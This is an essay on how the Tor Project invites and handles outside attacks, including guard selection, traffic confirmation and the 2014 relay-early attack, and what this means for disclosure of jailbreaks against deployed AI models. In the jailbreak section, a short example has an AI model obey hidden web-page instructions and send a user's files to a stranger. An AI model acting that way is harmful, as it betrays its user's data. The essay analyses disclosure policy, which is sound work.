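# Welcoming attacks on a deployed system: the Tor Project's practice and outside testing of AI models

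## What Tor is, and what counts as an attack on Tor or on an AI model

Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers that lets people use the internet without revealing who is talking to whom. The Tor Project, a nonprofit that depends on donations, develops the software and gives it away. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026) reports that more than 4 million people were using the network at any given moment in the first nine months of 2026. Many of them just don't want their internet provider to watch them. Others face greater risks. *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!* (pavel, 2026) reports survey answers from about 50,000 users, more than one in five of whom said that their activity online could expose them to criminalization or violence.

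The Tor Project asks outsiders to attack its system. Over two decades it has developed rules for this: a safety review for risky experiments, a channel for reports, a limit on how long a fault stays secret, and credit for whoever found it. Companies that offer AI models to the public have to decide whether to ban, ignore, pay or thank the outsiders who keep finding ways around the models' safeguards. How far Tor's rules would suit an AI company depends on how the two kinds of system work and how they break.

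### One connection through three relays

Suppose a woman wants to read a news site that her government blocks. She opens Tor Browser, and the Tor software on her computer (the client) downloads a list of relays, the servers that pass Tor traffic along. 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard* lists about 10,000 relays, and the client picks three.

The client then builds a path through the relays, called a circuit, one relay at a time. The method comes from *Tor*, the 2004 design paper by Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson. The client contacts the first relay, the guard, and agrees on a secret key with it. It then reaches the second relay through the guard and agrees on another key, which the guard cannot read. It does the same with the third relay, the exit, through the first two. To ask for the news page, the client encrypts the request three times, with the exit's layer innermost. The guard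 removes the outer layer and passes the still-encrypted request to the middle relay, which removes the next layer. The exit removes the last layer, reads the request, and opens an ordinary connection to the news site. The page returns by the same route, with each relay adding a layer of encryption, and the client removes all three.

The guard's operator can see the woman's internet address but not what she is reading. The middle relay's operator sees only two other relays. The exit's operator can see the name of the news site and read any traffic to it that isn't separately encrypted, but cannot tell who asked for it. Linking her to the site takes information from both ends of the path, which no single relay has.

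After about ten minutes, the client sends new connections through a fresh circuit, which makes it harder to link the user's earlier browsing to her later browsing (see the Tor Project's *What Tor is, how it works, and why people use it*). But it keeps the same guard, the first relay in the circuit, for months. *Anonymity with Tor*, a survey of attacks on the network by Karunanayake, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), explains that a client that kept choosing new first relays would eventually choose a hostile one. If an attacker held 1 percent of the entry capacity and the client drew a new guard for each circuit, the chance of choosing the attacker's guard at least once in a hundred circuits would be about 63 percent.

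The news site in this example is an ordinary site whose server anyone can locate. An onion service is a site that people can reach only through Tor, which hides the site's location as well as the visitor's. The service picks a few relays as introduction points, keeps circuits open to them, and publishes their names in a signed notice. A visitor's client reads the notice, chooses another relay as a meeting place, and tells the service about it through an introduction point. The service then builds its own circuit to that relay, which connects the two circuits. Traffic passes through six relays and never leaves Tor through an exit, and neither side learns the other's address.

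### The directory authorities

All of this depends on the list of relays. An attacker who could give one user a separate list could fill it with his own machines. About ten servers, called directory authorities, are meant to prevent this. Each sends the others a signed summary of the relays it has found, they combine the summaries into one signed list, and every client uses that same list.

The people who run the authorities can also leave a relay off the list, or flag it so that clients stop using it for certain purposes. Under the Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations*, they decide based on whether the relay does the network more good than harm, and use their judgment in unclear cases. The policy also limits the Tor Project's employees and board members to a small minority of the authority operators, because the organization should not be able to identify users.

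On October 2, 2026, 333 exit relays, roughly a tenth of all exits, began intercepting logins to remote servers. Attackers had broken into the machines in August. *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they stole passwords from people who accepted a changed security key. *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (kaba.cx, 2026) is the account of one user who saw the resulting warning and wrote to the Tor Project's network health team that evening. Two days later the team alerted the relays' operators, and the relays received a "BadExit" flag, which stops clients from leaving the network through them. The attackers restarted many of the machines the next day and found that the relays could serve only as middle relays.

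The Tor Project could not simply switch the machines off, since they belonged to volunteers. The hijacking was bad, but it did not by itself reveal who anyone was, because the attackers held exits, and someone running an exit can see a connection's destination but not where it started.

### What Tor does not promise

In traffic confirmation, someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection links them without needing any keys. A burst of data leaves the woman's house, a burst of about the same size reaches the news site a moment later, and after enough of these the match is beyond reasonable doubt. The observer might run both the guard and the exit, or might be an internet provider that can see both links. In 2009 the Tor Project's *One cell is enough to break Tor's anonymity* reported that simple statistics are enough to make the match, and that the researcher Steven Murdoch had reached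 high confidence while seeing only one packet in 2,000 on each side.

For decades, some anonymity systems have partly obscured the timing of messages by shuffling them and holding them back, sometimes for hours. Tor's designers rejected this approach because such delays would make web browsing impractical. They also expected a slow network to attract few users, which would weaken its protection because Tor hides each user among the others. Dingledine and colleagues therefore listed end-to-end timing attacks among the problems Tor does not claim to solve, and the Tor Project's *Limitations and remaining attacks against Tor's anonymity* still warns users about them.

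What Tor offers instead is poor odds for the attacker. If hostile relays make up a fraction c/n of the network's entry and exit capacity, and clients choose at random, the attacker holds both ends of a circuit with probability (c/n)². A tenth of the capacity yields a hundredth of the traffic. (The use of long-lived guards changes this figure somewhat.)

The estimate holds only if the attacker cannot influence which relays the client uses, and outside research on this point changed what Tor accepted and what it tried to prevent. In a tagging attack, a hostile guard alters the data slightly and a hostile exit recognizes the alteration. In 2009 the Tor Project held that this gained an attacker nothing over passive watching, and said it would work harder on the problem if somebody showed otherwise. In 2012 pseudonymous researchers argued that tagging did give the attacker an advantage. When the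 exit is honest, the altered circuit fails, and the client tries again until it reaches a hostile one. The hostile guard ends up carrying only traffic that the attacker can identify, and the attacker's share rises from (c/n)² toward c/n, or from a hundredth toward a tenth in the example.

Perry (2023), in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, ranks tagging as the most severe attack of its kind yet found in Tor, and Tor's developers have since built a new form of circuit encryption to stop it. His proposal, which is still open, would drop the old rule that put all traffic confirmation out of scope. Anyone analyzing a weakness would instead estimate how often the attack gives a wrong answer, what position in the network it requires and how many users it affects. That seems a better way to sort attacks than the old rule, which treated an attack that works instantly and silently as no worse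 than one that needs weeks of observation.

Some attacks on Tor threaten the service rather than its users' anonymity. In November 2026, somebody was flooding the relays with traffic. The Tor Project responded with a new version of its software, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* that one of the faults it fixed was in the flood defenses themselves. A fault like that is at least easy to classify, because the code did something its developers did not intend.

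### Jailbreaks and software faults

A deployed model is an AI model that the public can already use, through a product such as a chatbot or through a programming interface. Its developer usually protects it in several layers. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model before release to decline certain requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon. The second is filters, which are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that run while the model is in use. They check what the user types, what the model produces, or both, and block what breaks the rules. The developer can also review how customers use the model and ban those who keep trying to get around the rules.

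A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. It differs from an ordinary software fault in the product around the model, such as a mistake in a chatbot's login system that lets one customer read another's conversations. An engineer can find the faulty lines of code, change them, and test that the fix works. A jailbreak can succeed even when all the code runs as intended, because the failure lies in what the model learned, which is spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The developer can train the model further or adjust a filter, but neither step guarantees that a reworded version of the jailbreak will fail.

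Some cases fall in between. If a web page contains hidden instructions and an AI assistant that reads the page obeys them and sends its user's files to a stranger, the weakness is in the model's behavior, but the damage looks like ordinary data theft. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "flaw" broadly enough to cover all these cases, as any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. It defines an "incident" as an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

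Developers make narrower distinctions. Longpre and colleagues found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt-based attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability program, while reports of forbidden content go elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for content and another for vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a jailbreak must therefore work out how the company classifies it before reporting it, and the classification may vary between companies.

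Traffic confirmation resembles a jailbreak more closely than Tor's other problems do. Both come from what makes the system useful (Tor's speed and the AI model's readiness to answer almost anything) rather than from a coding mistake. They differ in that Tor's designers announced in advance that they would not try to stop an observer at both ends of a connection, whereas a jailbreak defeats an AI developer's attempt to prevent the forbidden output.

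### The vocabulary of disclosure, and what differs between the two

Security researchers had terms for handling such discoveries before AI companies needed them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the system's owner about a fault, and the two agree on when to publish it. The embargo is the period in which they agree to keep it secret. A safe harbor is the owner's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a fault that falls within the owner's published scope.

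The Tor Project is a nonprofit with open-source code and a network that volunteers run, while most leading AI developers are companies with closed models and terms of use that customers have to accept. Some of Tor's arrangements may depend on these differences, and an AI company could not simply copy them.

Openness probably matters most. Anyone can read Tor's code and set up a private copy of the network to attack, without asking permission. The Tor Project goes further and offers researchers data about the live network, a collection of attack tools, and even a visit from one of its own researchers. Someone testing a closed model has to do it on the company's machines, through an account that the company can close. A safe harbor is therefore worth more to that tester than to most people who study Tor, which is why researchers have pressed AI developers to grant one. (Some developers do publish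 their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can test a copy of those at home.)

Tor's openness also makes it hard to keep a fault secret for long. When Tor's developers repair one, the repair appears in public code, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. Volunteers then have to install the new version on thousands of machines. An AI company can change a filter on its own servers overnight and tell nobody. A fault could therefore stay secret indefinitely unless the company chose to disclose it, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether the company had fixed it.

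Nonprofit status bears mainly on money. Credit costs a donor-funded organization nothing and bounties do, while a large company can afford both.

The safety review is needed because an experiment on the live Tor network can expose strangers who never agreed to take part, as an attack in 2014 did. This need seems not to depend on any of the points above. A person testing a chatbot for jailbreaks usually sees only their own conversation, so they have less need of a review. They do need one if the output would be dangerous whoever had it, or if the model can act on other people's computers.

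## 2002 to 2013: Tor asks researchers to attack it

Dingledine, one of Tor's three designers, announced in the mailing-list post *pre-alpha* (2002) that the network was running and asked readers to install the program and tell him where it failed. A year later, in *Tor is free* (2003), he released the code under a license that let anyone copy and change it, but asked people to check with him before sharing it during the first weeks. The design paper followed in 2004.

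An early version of the Tor Project's *Research* page openly invited attacks: "We need people to attack the system, quantify defenses, etc." It listed four problems to start on, including weaknesses the developers already knew about. One problem was how much traffic an observer needs to see to be confident of a match in a traffic confirmation attack. Another was how to protect Tor's servers from overloading, since the developers conceded that it was "not that hard" to knock them out this way.

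Tor's developers asked researchers to attack the network because they did not know how well it protected users' anonymity. The early software displayed a warning at startup not to rely on it for strong anonymity. Years later, in the Tor Project's *Research problem*, the developers still wanted a better estimate of how often an attacker who ran or watched part of the network could see both ends of a user's connection. Their usual graph, which showed the number of relays over time, could not be used to measure this.

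### What Tor offers an attacker

The Tor Project's current research page describes the data it offers researchers, which cover the number and speed of relays, the number of users, and the kinds of traffic that leave the network. Researchers can ask for more data, and the staff will work with them to collect it safely. The project also offers a collection of attack tools, partly because the code behind published attacks is hard to find, and partly because many research groups were each building the same measurement software.

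The page also urges researchers to talk to the staff early, because several groups often run experiments on the network at once without knowing about each other, while the developers keep changing the software. If one group measures a sudden slowdown, another group's experiment may have caused it.

Shadow, a simulator that runs the actual Tor software on an imitation of the internet, lets researchers test attacks that are too risky to try on real users. A simulated attack cannot expose anybody, but its results are only as good as the model of the network's traffic. Rob Jansen, who created Shadow, compared it with other options at a 2012 workshop. According to a report by USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, he described the live network as realistic but difficult to manage for research, and gave distributed test systems and simulation as alternatives. In 2014 arma recommended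 Shadow for testing attack ideas in the lab, in *Tor security advisory*.

Tor's researchers also meet regularly at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. According to the research page, anyone interested in anonymity must go, and stipends are generally available for people whose presence would benefit the community. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart* reports that almost every major security conference now has a paper that analyzes, attacks or improves Tor. When a user asked in 2013 what the developers thought of a new paper on unmasking Tor users, Dingledine replied in *New paper : Users Get Routed* that the paper's authors were "part of the Tor research community" and promised a post on how the developers should respond.

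### Locating hidden servers

In 2006 Lasse Øverlier, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Paul Syverson, of the US Naval Research Laboratory and one of Tor's designers, published *Locating Hidden Servers*. The paper showed that an attacker with one hostile relay could locate an onion service, usually within minutes. Tor adopted guards because of this attack.

An onion service builds a new circuit to a meeting place when a visitor arrives, and at the time it chose every relay in that circuit afresh. An attacker could therefore run a relay and reconnect to the service repeatedly until it chose his relay as its first. As the visitor, he knew exactly when data moved and in which direction, so he could pick out that pattern among the few hundred circuits passing through his relay. If the address on the far side of the matching circuit was missing from the public list of relays,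 it belonged to the hidden server.

Øverlier and Syverson ran four tests on the live network, which then had about 250 relays, and found the server after 3, 3, 15 and 28 minutes. Their relay appeared on 150 of the 2,545 circuits they induced, far more than if Tor had picked relays evenly. It was chosen so often because it had reported a false uptime and the maximum bandwidth to the directory, which had no reliable way to check. The tests also exposed an undocumented quirk in Tor's code, which the developers also changed. Circuits that a service kept in reserve almost always ended at an exit relay, so an attacker's relay that refused exit traffic was nearly always in one of the first two positions, where the attacker wanted it.

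The two researchers attacked only servers they had set up, one in Europe and one in the United States, citing possible legal trouble if they targeted anyone else's. But their relay carried strangers' traffic and logged its timing, with the internet addresses disguised.

They also held back their announcement until, in their words, countermeasures were "available and deployed". That description was generous, because two days before the first public talk, Dingledine (2006) warned in *Tor security advisory* that every stable version of Tor was vulnerable. Operators of onion services could install an experimental release that might have other bugs, switch their service off for possibly several months, or choose a few entry relays by hand.

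The experimental release introduced long-lived guards, which Matthew Wright and three colleagues had proposed in 2003 under the name "helper nodes". Tor's designers knew of the idea and had listed its usefulness against this kind of attack as an open question. Dingledine's version also picked replacements when guards went offline and returned to the old ones when they came back, so that users would not lose access to Tor. The developers built guards in response to a working attack, after almost three years of not acting on the theory alone.

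The repair was incomplete. Øverlier and Syverson gave their own server three fixed guards and attacked it again. They could no longer find the server directly, but they identified the guards within hours. An opponent could then break into one of those machines or watch its connection. The researchers suggested a second layer of fixed relays behind the first. In 2013 the developers were still discussing how to keep attackers from finding an onion service's guards. The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* now requires a second layer by default for all onion services.

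### What a guard changes, in numbers

Guards protect ordinary browsing as well, and the Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* gives the arithmetic. Suppose an attacker holds 5 percent of the network's capacity at each end of the path, and a user's client picks fresh relays for every path. As before, his chance of seeing both ends of any one path, F, is his share squared, or 0.25 percent. But a regular user builds a great many paths. The chance that the attacker sees both ends of at least one path out of C is 1 − (1 − F)^C. For 500 paths it is

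1 − 0.9975^500 ≈ 0.71.

About 71 percent of users would be exposed at least once.

If each user instead chooses one guard and keeps it, 95 percent of users have an honest guard, and the attacker never sees both ends of any of their paths. The other 5 percent have a hostile guard, and after 500 paths they are practically certain to have also used one of the attacker's exits.

| First relay | Paths exposed, on average | Users exposed at least once in 500 paths |
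|---|---|---|
| New for every path | 0.25% | about 71% |
| One of three fixed guards | 0.25% | about 14% |
| One fixed guard | 0.25% | about 5% |

The middle column does not change. Guards leave the attacker with the same share of the traffic but concentrate it on fewer people. A user with a hostile guard is worse off than before, since the attacker sees both ends of about 25 of her 500 paths instead of the one or two expected without guards. The trade makes sense if a single exposure can do most of the damage, as it can for someone who visits a banned site under a government that punishes it.

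The calculation assumes that clients choose relays at random in proportion to capacity, that the attacker's share of capacity stays constant, and that he matches the two ends of a path instantly and without error. It also assumes that he runs relays but does not watch the internet links between them and, most importantly, that the user never has to replace her guard. An onion service is more exposed than a browsing user because the attacker can visit it and so already holds one end of the path. He needs only the first relay, and he can make the service build as many new circuits as he likes.

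Clients have to replace guards that go offline, and until 2013 Tor also replaced working guards every month or two to spread the load. In *Better guard rotation parameters* (2011), Dingledine asked researchers how much risk each replacement added and how many guards a client should have. The Tor Project reviewed answers from three research groups in *Improving Tor's anonymity by changing guard parameters* (2013), and all of them were bad news for Tor. Alex Biryukov and two colleagues in Luxembourg calculated that an attacker with 13.8 percent of the network would have a more than 90 percent chance of becoming a guard for any given onion service within eight months.

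Aaron Johnson and colleagues used historical records of the network to simulate its users. When users rotated three guards, an attacker who ran a tenth of the guard capacity saw both ends of a connection for more than 80 percent of users within six months. At Dingledine's request, Johnson then simulated users who kept one guard and never replaced it on purpose. The attacker started with 10 percent of users, as the simple calculation predicts, and still had under 25 percent after six months. The increase came from honest guards that left the network, which forced users to choose new ones.

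Using one guard instead of three would reduce performance by up to 60 percent for half of Tor's users, because they would no longer have other guards to average out a slow one. The developers accepted this loss, and the Tor Project's current settings give a client one guard for its ordinary traffic.

### Long paths and the "relay early" cell

The second case began with an attack that had stopped working. In 2005 Steven Murdoch and George Danezis had shown, in a test on 13 relays, that an attacker could find the relays on somebody's path by overloading relays one at a time and watching for delays. By 2008 Tor had about 1,500 relays and far more traffic. Evans, Dingledine and Grothoff repeated the attack with Murdoch's code in *A Practical Congestion Attack on Tor Using Long Paths* (2009) and found that it no longer distinguished an overloaded relay from a busy one. It rated one relay they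 had left alone as more suspicious (1.34) than one they had attacked (0.53).

They then built a stronger version of the attack by exploiting a weakness in Tor's design. A relay has information only about its neighbors on a circuit, so it cannot detect how long the circuit is or whether it has already carried the same data. An attacker could therefore build a circuit that looped through one relay repeatedly. A 24-step circuit passed through the target relay eight times, so the target had to process each byte the attacker sent eight times. The attacker, who also ran the victim's exit, had the victim's browser send a small request every second. If the requests slowed down whenever the attacker overloaded a particular relay, that relay was probably the victim's guard.

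Busy relays produced false alarms, so Evans and colleagues repeated the measurements on the most suspicious candidates. In a trial with about 250 candidates, the true guard ranked first by a clear margin. The attack identified only the guard, so an attacker would still have had to break into it to learn who the user was.

The researchers tried to unmask only their own client, but the relays belonged to other people. According to the paper, the experiments sometimes overloaded relays with traffic and knocked them out for a while. Tor had no procedure for reviewing such tests in advance. One contributor to the Tor Project's notes for a 2011 panel on research ethics thought university ethics boards were a good idea in principle but were not trained to judge this kind of work.

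Dingledine and Christian Grothoff had thought of the fix before the paper, at a conference in 2004, when long circuits seemed only to waste the network's bandwidth. *Proposal* (Dingledine, 2007), posted to a public mailing list in March 2007, described both the weakness and the fix. Tor sends data in fixed-size packets called cells. A client may mark a few cells on each circuit as "relay early", and only those may carry an instruction to extend the circuit by another relay. A relay that receives too many of them closes the circuit. The final text, *Avoiding infinite length circuits* (Dingledine, 2007), sets the limit at eight "for no terribly good reason". Relays can thus limit the length of a path without knowing where on it they are.

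Relays began to enforce the limit in 2008, and Evans and colleagues credit that change to their work. Older releases could not mark cells in this way, so the last part of the rule had to wait until those releases were no longer in use. *Implement the last of proposal 110* (Mathewson, 2011) added it in October 2011, more than four years after the public proposal. Even with the rule in place, an attacker could leave Tor at the end of one circuit, re-enter it through an outside server, and chain circuits together, so Evans and colleagues called a full defense an open problem. In 2014 the developers discovered that somebody had used the new cell to signal between hostile relays.

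### Tor's complaints about the attacks it gets

The developers complain on their research page that too many conference submissions "make bad assumptions and end up solving the wrong problem". This can happen in research on traffic confirmation, which means matching the two ends of a connection. Researchers generally agree that matching is easy with a handful of candidates, but Tor carries millions of connections. A test that wrongly matches one in a thousand unrelated connections would produce about a thousand false matches in a million, alongside the one true match. Dingledine pointed out in 2013 that one of the three guard studies skipped this problem by assuming perfect matching. He also noted that part of another study simulated only users in or near Germany, where many relays are, so its results might not hold elsewhere.

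The other complaint is about incentives. According to the research page, most researchers find new attacks "easy and fun", while academia gives them little reason to work on defenses. The Tor Project's *How to Do Effective and Impactful Tor Research* adds that a researcher can stop as soon as an attack on a well-known system works and still publish at a top conference. Small or specially chosen datasets can hide an attack's faults from reviewers, and the pressure to publish rewards researchers who don't leave code and data that others can check.

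The same post acknowledges that one person can rarely devise a complete defense against a new attack, especially if the defense would mean redesigning the system. It instead asks researchers who find attacks for a partial defense and a standard way to measure later defenses. As an incentive, it says that later papers on both attacks and defenses will cite whoever sets the standard.

The 2006 and 2009 papers went beyond describing an attack. Øverlier and Syverson also tested guards, and Evans and colleagues helped build the limit on path length. But a designer of Tor co-wrote each paper, so neither shows what happens when outsiders accept the invitation to attack it. The same is true of two of the three guard studies, one co-written by Dingledine and the other by Syverson. The third, from the Luxembourg group, is better evidence because none of its authors had designed Tor, and Dingledine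 cited their calculation when he argued that clients should have fewer guards and keep them longer.

### Whether publication helped users more than attackers

The case for publishing attacks is strongest for guards. The theory behind the 2006 attack had been public since 2002, and anybody with one machine could have carried it out. In January 2007 somebody writing as Wikileaks asked on a Tor mailing list whether flooding relays could reveal a hidden server. Syverson (2007) replied in *flooding attacks to discover hidden services* that this was roughly the attack he had already carried out, and that guards had made it much less effective. If he and Øverlier had not published their attack, onion services would probably have stayed exposed to anyone who had the same idea and kept it secret.

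The balance is less clear with long paths. Attackers could read about the weakness in March 2007, and users had no protection until 2008. Neither Dingledine nor Evans and colleagues report anyone else exploiting it in that time, but a relay overloaded by an attack looks much like a busy one, so an attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

A harder test is a list of attacks that Tor published itself. In *Ten ways to discover Tor bridges*, Dingledine (2011) described ten ways a government could find bridges, the unlisted relays that serve people in countries where the public ones are blocked. He suggested defenses for each, many of them not yet built, and ended by asking "What did I miss?" Censors learned little from three of the methods. China had already used the first one twice, in 2009 and 2010; Iran had twice blocked Tor by recognizing its traffic; and there were early signs that China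 was probing suspected bridges. Academics had already published at least two of the others. The rest may have given a censor new ideas, or may have attracted a researcher who built the defense first.

Except in the case of guards, the claim that publication helps users more than attackers is plausible but unproven. To test it, somebody would need to know when each attack was published, when most users had a fix, and when an opponent first used it. They would also need to include attacks that led to no change in Tor, since counting only the successes makes any policy look good. AlSabah and Goldberg, in *Performance and Security Improvements for Tor*, found more than three dozen proposals for improving the system, which would be a starting point for tracking defenses. The date of first use is the hardest to find because an observer who passively matches traffic leaves no trace, and it may only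 come out through court records or leaked documents. Attacks on bridges would be easier to study, since users notice when a censor blocks one.

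## 2014 to 2016: an attack on real users, and the safety board that followed

On July 4, 2014, the Tor Project removed about 115 relays from the network. The relays had joined on January 30, and sometime before the removal their operators had begun linking users' internet addresses to the onion services those users looked up. Earlier researchers had tried to unmask only their own servers and clients, but these operators targeted anyone whose traffic reached their relays.

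### How the attack worked

Tor keeps onion services' signed notices on relays that have stayed up long enough to earn a flag as onion service directories. To fetch a notice, a visitor's client builds a circuit to one of these directories and requests it. The directory's operator can see which service was requested but can't identify the visitor, and whoever runs the client's guard can see the visitor's IP address but can't read the request.

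The attackers' relays had earned the flags to serve as both guards and directories. Dingledine explained in Tor's security advisory that when an attacking relay received a request as a directory, it sent the service's name back along the circuit, hidden in the cell headers. It encoded the name as a sequence of ordinary and "relay early" cells, much as Morse code uses dots and dashes. If the attackers also ran the user's guard, that guard read the name and could store it with the user's address.

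Tor had introduced the "relay early" cell in 2008 to stop people from building endless circuits, but the cell also made this attack possible. Relays limited the number of these cells traveling away from the user but, as a side effect of a later repair, not the number coming back. Honest relays never sent any toward the user, so a hostile guard that saw one could be sure where it came from.

The mark removed the guesswork of passive traffic confirmation. It could also carry a signal from the far end of the path back to the guard, which earlier tagging attacks could not do. Those attacks altered a cell's encrypted contents, and a guard cannot read contents altered at the far end. This mark was in the cell headers, which every relay on the path can read. Dingledine called the method "pretty neat from a research perspective".

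The attackers could learn that someone at a certain address had looked up a certain onion service, but they probably could not see whether that person then opened the site or which pages they read. People who ran onion services faced a greater risk, because a service has to publish its notice to the same directories, and a hostile guard could then learn where the service was. Tor found no evidence that the attackers ran exits, so ordinary browsing was a less likely target. Dingledine advised everyone who had run or visited an onion service between early February and July 4 to assume that the attack had affected them, and suggested that operators consider moving their servers.

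### How many users had a hostile guard

The relays together held about 6.4 percent of the network's guard capacity, and each client then used three guards. By the same reasoning as in the earlier guard calculation, the chance that at least one of a user's three guards was hostile was

1 − (1 − 0.064)³ ≈ 0.18.

About 18 percent of users would have had a hostile guard at any one time, compared with 6.4 percent if each had used only one guard. The figure for the whole period could be higher because clients still replaced their guards from time to time, and one that went through six guards during the attack had about a 33 percent chance of drawing a hostile one. It could also be lower because the relays had to receive the guard flag first, so their share cannot have been 6.4 percent from the first day.

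Besides a hostile guard, the attackers needed one of their relays to be the directory that answered the request. If they answered a fraction h of all requests, they could link about 0.064 × h of all requests to a user, however many guards each client had. Someone who looked up a single service once would probably have escaped, but someone who ran a service behind a hostile guard probably would not, because the service publishes its notice repeatedly and the directories responsible for it change over time.

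Tor's monitoring software detected the relays when they joined the network, as a large group of new machines in two blocks of internet addresses, but the developers decided that the group was too small a part of the network to worry about. An attack on this scale did not require a government's budget. One reader of the advisory estimated that renting 115 servers for the five months at $30 each per month would have cost about $17,000.

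The developers released a version of Tor that stopped relays from passing the mark along and that warned users whose clients received one. They also prepared to move clients from three guards to one. Neither step ended traffic confirmation, and Dingledine conceded that a statistical attack without any mark would probably have worked just as well against the same users.

### Why Tor called the attack irresponsible

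In July 2014, Dingledine did not know whether the attack was a research project. If it was, he wrote, the researchers had carried it out irresponsibly, mainly because they had put the name of the onion service into the mark itself. Anyone who ran a relay on the path could read the name. The attackers could have sent a random number instead and kept a private list matching numbers to services.

Encryption between relays hid the mark from outsiders. But an intelligence agency might record traffic as it enters the guards and read the marks years later if it learned to break that encryption. Removing the relays on July 4 did nothing about such recordings, so Dingledine wrote that the attack put users at risk "indefinitely into the future". The attackers could easily have avoided this by using a private list of numbers, which suggests that they had not thought much about the people whose traffic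 they were marking.

He added that it was probably legally unwise for researchers to alter strangers' traffic at one end and wiretap it at the other. Tor also did not know what data the attackers had kept, how they were protecting it, or whether they meant to destroy it.

### Months of questions

The Tor Project already had a good idea who the attackers were. Two researchers at CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had proposed a talk for Black Hat, a large security conference, on how to unmask Tor users cheaply. CERT was an odd source for such an attack, because its job was to pass reports of software faults to whoever could fix them and later to tell the public. It began as a clearinghouse for these reports after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

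Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten pieced the dates together in *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014), published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The researchers proposed their Black Hat talk between February 18 and April 4, when the relays were already running. Tor heard about the work sometime between March and May and asked for details, which the researchers declined to give. In early June, Black Hat accepted the talk and posted a summary stating that the researchers had tried the attack on the live network. In late June, the researchers gave Tor a few hints. On July 21, Black Hat canceled the talk, saying Carnegie Mellon had not approved the material for release.

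Tor's developers learned what to look for from the hints, which concerned "relay early" cells, and found the relays within about two weeks. If they had received the same hints in March, they could probably have ended the attack about three months earlier.

Rumors spread that Tor had suppressed the talk. The Tor Project's *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (2014) denied asking for the cancellation and said the developers had been "informally shown some materials" but had never received the slides. It also said Tor was still working with CERT on a coordinated disclosure and hoped to complete it that week.

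In *Cancelled black hat talk*, Dingledine (2014) told Tor's mailing list that he thought he understood the attack and how to fix it. He had been trying to find "delicate" ways to tell the researchers so, because he did not want to discourage others from reporting what they found. He was still waiting for them to answer his email. Nine days later he wrote that he had "timed out on them", and Tor published the advisory and the repaired software without their help.

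Accounts differ on whether the researchers or CERT ever properly notified Tor. *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises*, on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, says the researchers gave no advance notice. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, said the same, but a month later added a correction that CERT "did disclose to Tor", without explaining when or how much. Tor's statements from 2014 describe partial contact: hints in June and talks about disclosure in July. Whatever CERT eventually passed on, Tor had no usable warning while the relays were in place, except for the hints at the very end.

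Felten could hardly think of an earlier case in which legitimate researchers had spent months attacking the security of real users on a large scale. He also pointed out that CERT's staff had done the opposite of each part of its mission by carrying out an attack, withholding details of the flaw from the people who could fix it, and still withholding them from the public after it was fixed.

### The alleged million dollars

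In November 2015 the news site Motherboard published a court filing from the case against a man accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market that operated as an onion service. According to the filing, he was identified through the work of a "university-based research institute". Within hours the Tor Project published *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?*, which accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon researchers to attack onion service users in a broad sweep and then search the results for people to charge.

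The Tor Project wrote that it had "been told" the payment was at least $1 million, but it published no document to support this. According to Popular Science's *Carnegie Mellon Weakly Denies That It Got Paid To Help FBI Crack Anonymity Tool*, the figure came from friends in the security community.

The Hill's *FBI denies paying $1M to unmask Web users* reported that the FBI called the allegation "inaccurate" but would not explain how it had identified the users. The FBI could have been disputing the sum, the purpose of a payment, or whether there was any payment at all. Carnegie Mellon University's *Media Statement* (2015) was no more direct. In it, the university complained of inaccurate reports, explained that it sometimes receives subpoenas for information about its research, and said that it "receives no funding for its compliance". That could be true even if someone had paid for the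 research itself. FCW's *CMU denies working for the FBI in targeting Tor users* (2015) described the denial as vague.

Three months later, a federal judge ruled on a request from Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of being an administrator of Silk Road 2.0, for more information about how the institute found him. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016) denied the request but named the Software Engineering Institute as the source of Farrell's internet address. The institute had obtained the address while running relays on the Tor network during research funded by the Department of Defense, and law enforcement then subpoenaed it.

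The order fits Carnegie Mellon's account better than Tor's. It identifies the Defense Department as the source of the money and explains how the FBI could have received the data without commissioning the attack. The claim of a $1 million payment remains unproven, but the order does not rule out a payment. It refers to contracts among the institute, the Defense Department and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and to meetings between the institute and the Justice Department. The order does not describe the technique, though the timing and the relays closely match the 2014 attack.

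The judge also held that the institute's work was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. He reasoned that Tor users give their internet addresses to strangers who run relays, so they cannot reasonably expect the addresses to stay private. This seems to overlook how Tor protects users. A user reveals her address to her guard, but she relies on the guard not knowing where her traffic is going. Farrell's address interested the police only because somebody had connected it to Silk Road 2.0.

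He also cited the Tor Project's own warnings that the network had weaknesses and that users might not remain anonymous. In his view, users had taken a gamble by using Tor despite these warnings. Tor publishes them so that people can judge their risks and researchers can work on the problems, but in this case they counted against a user in court.

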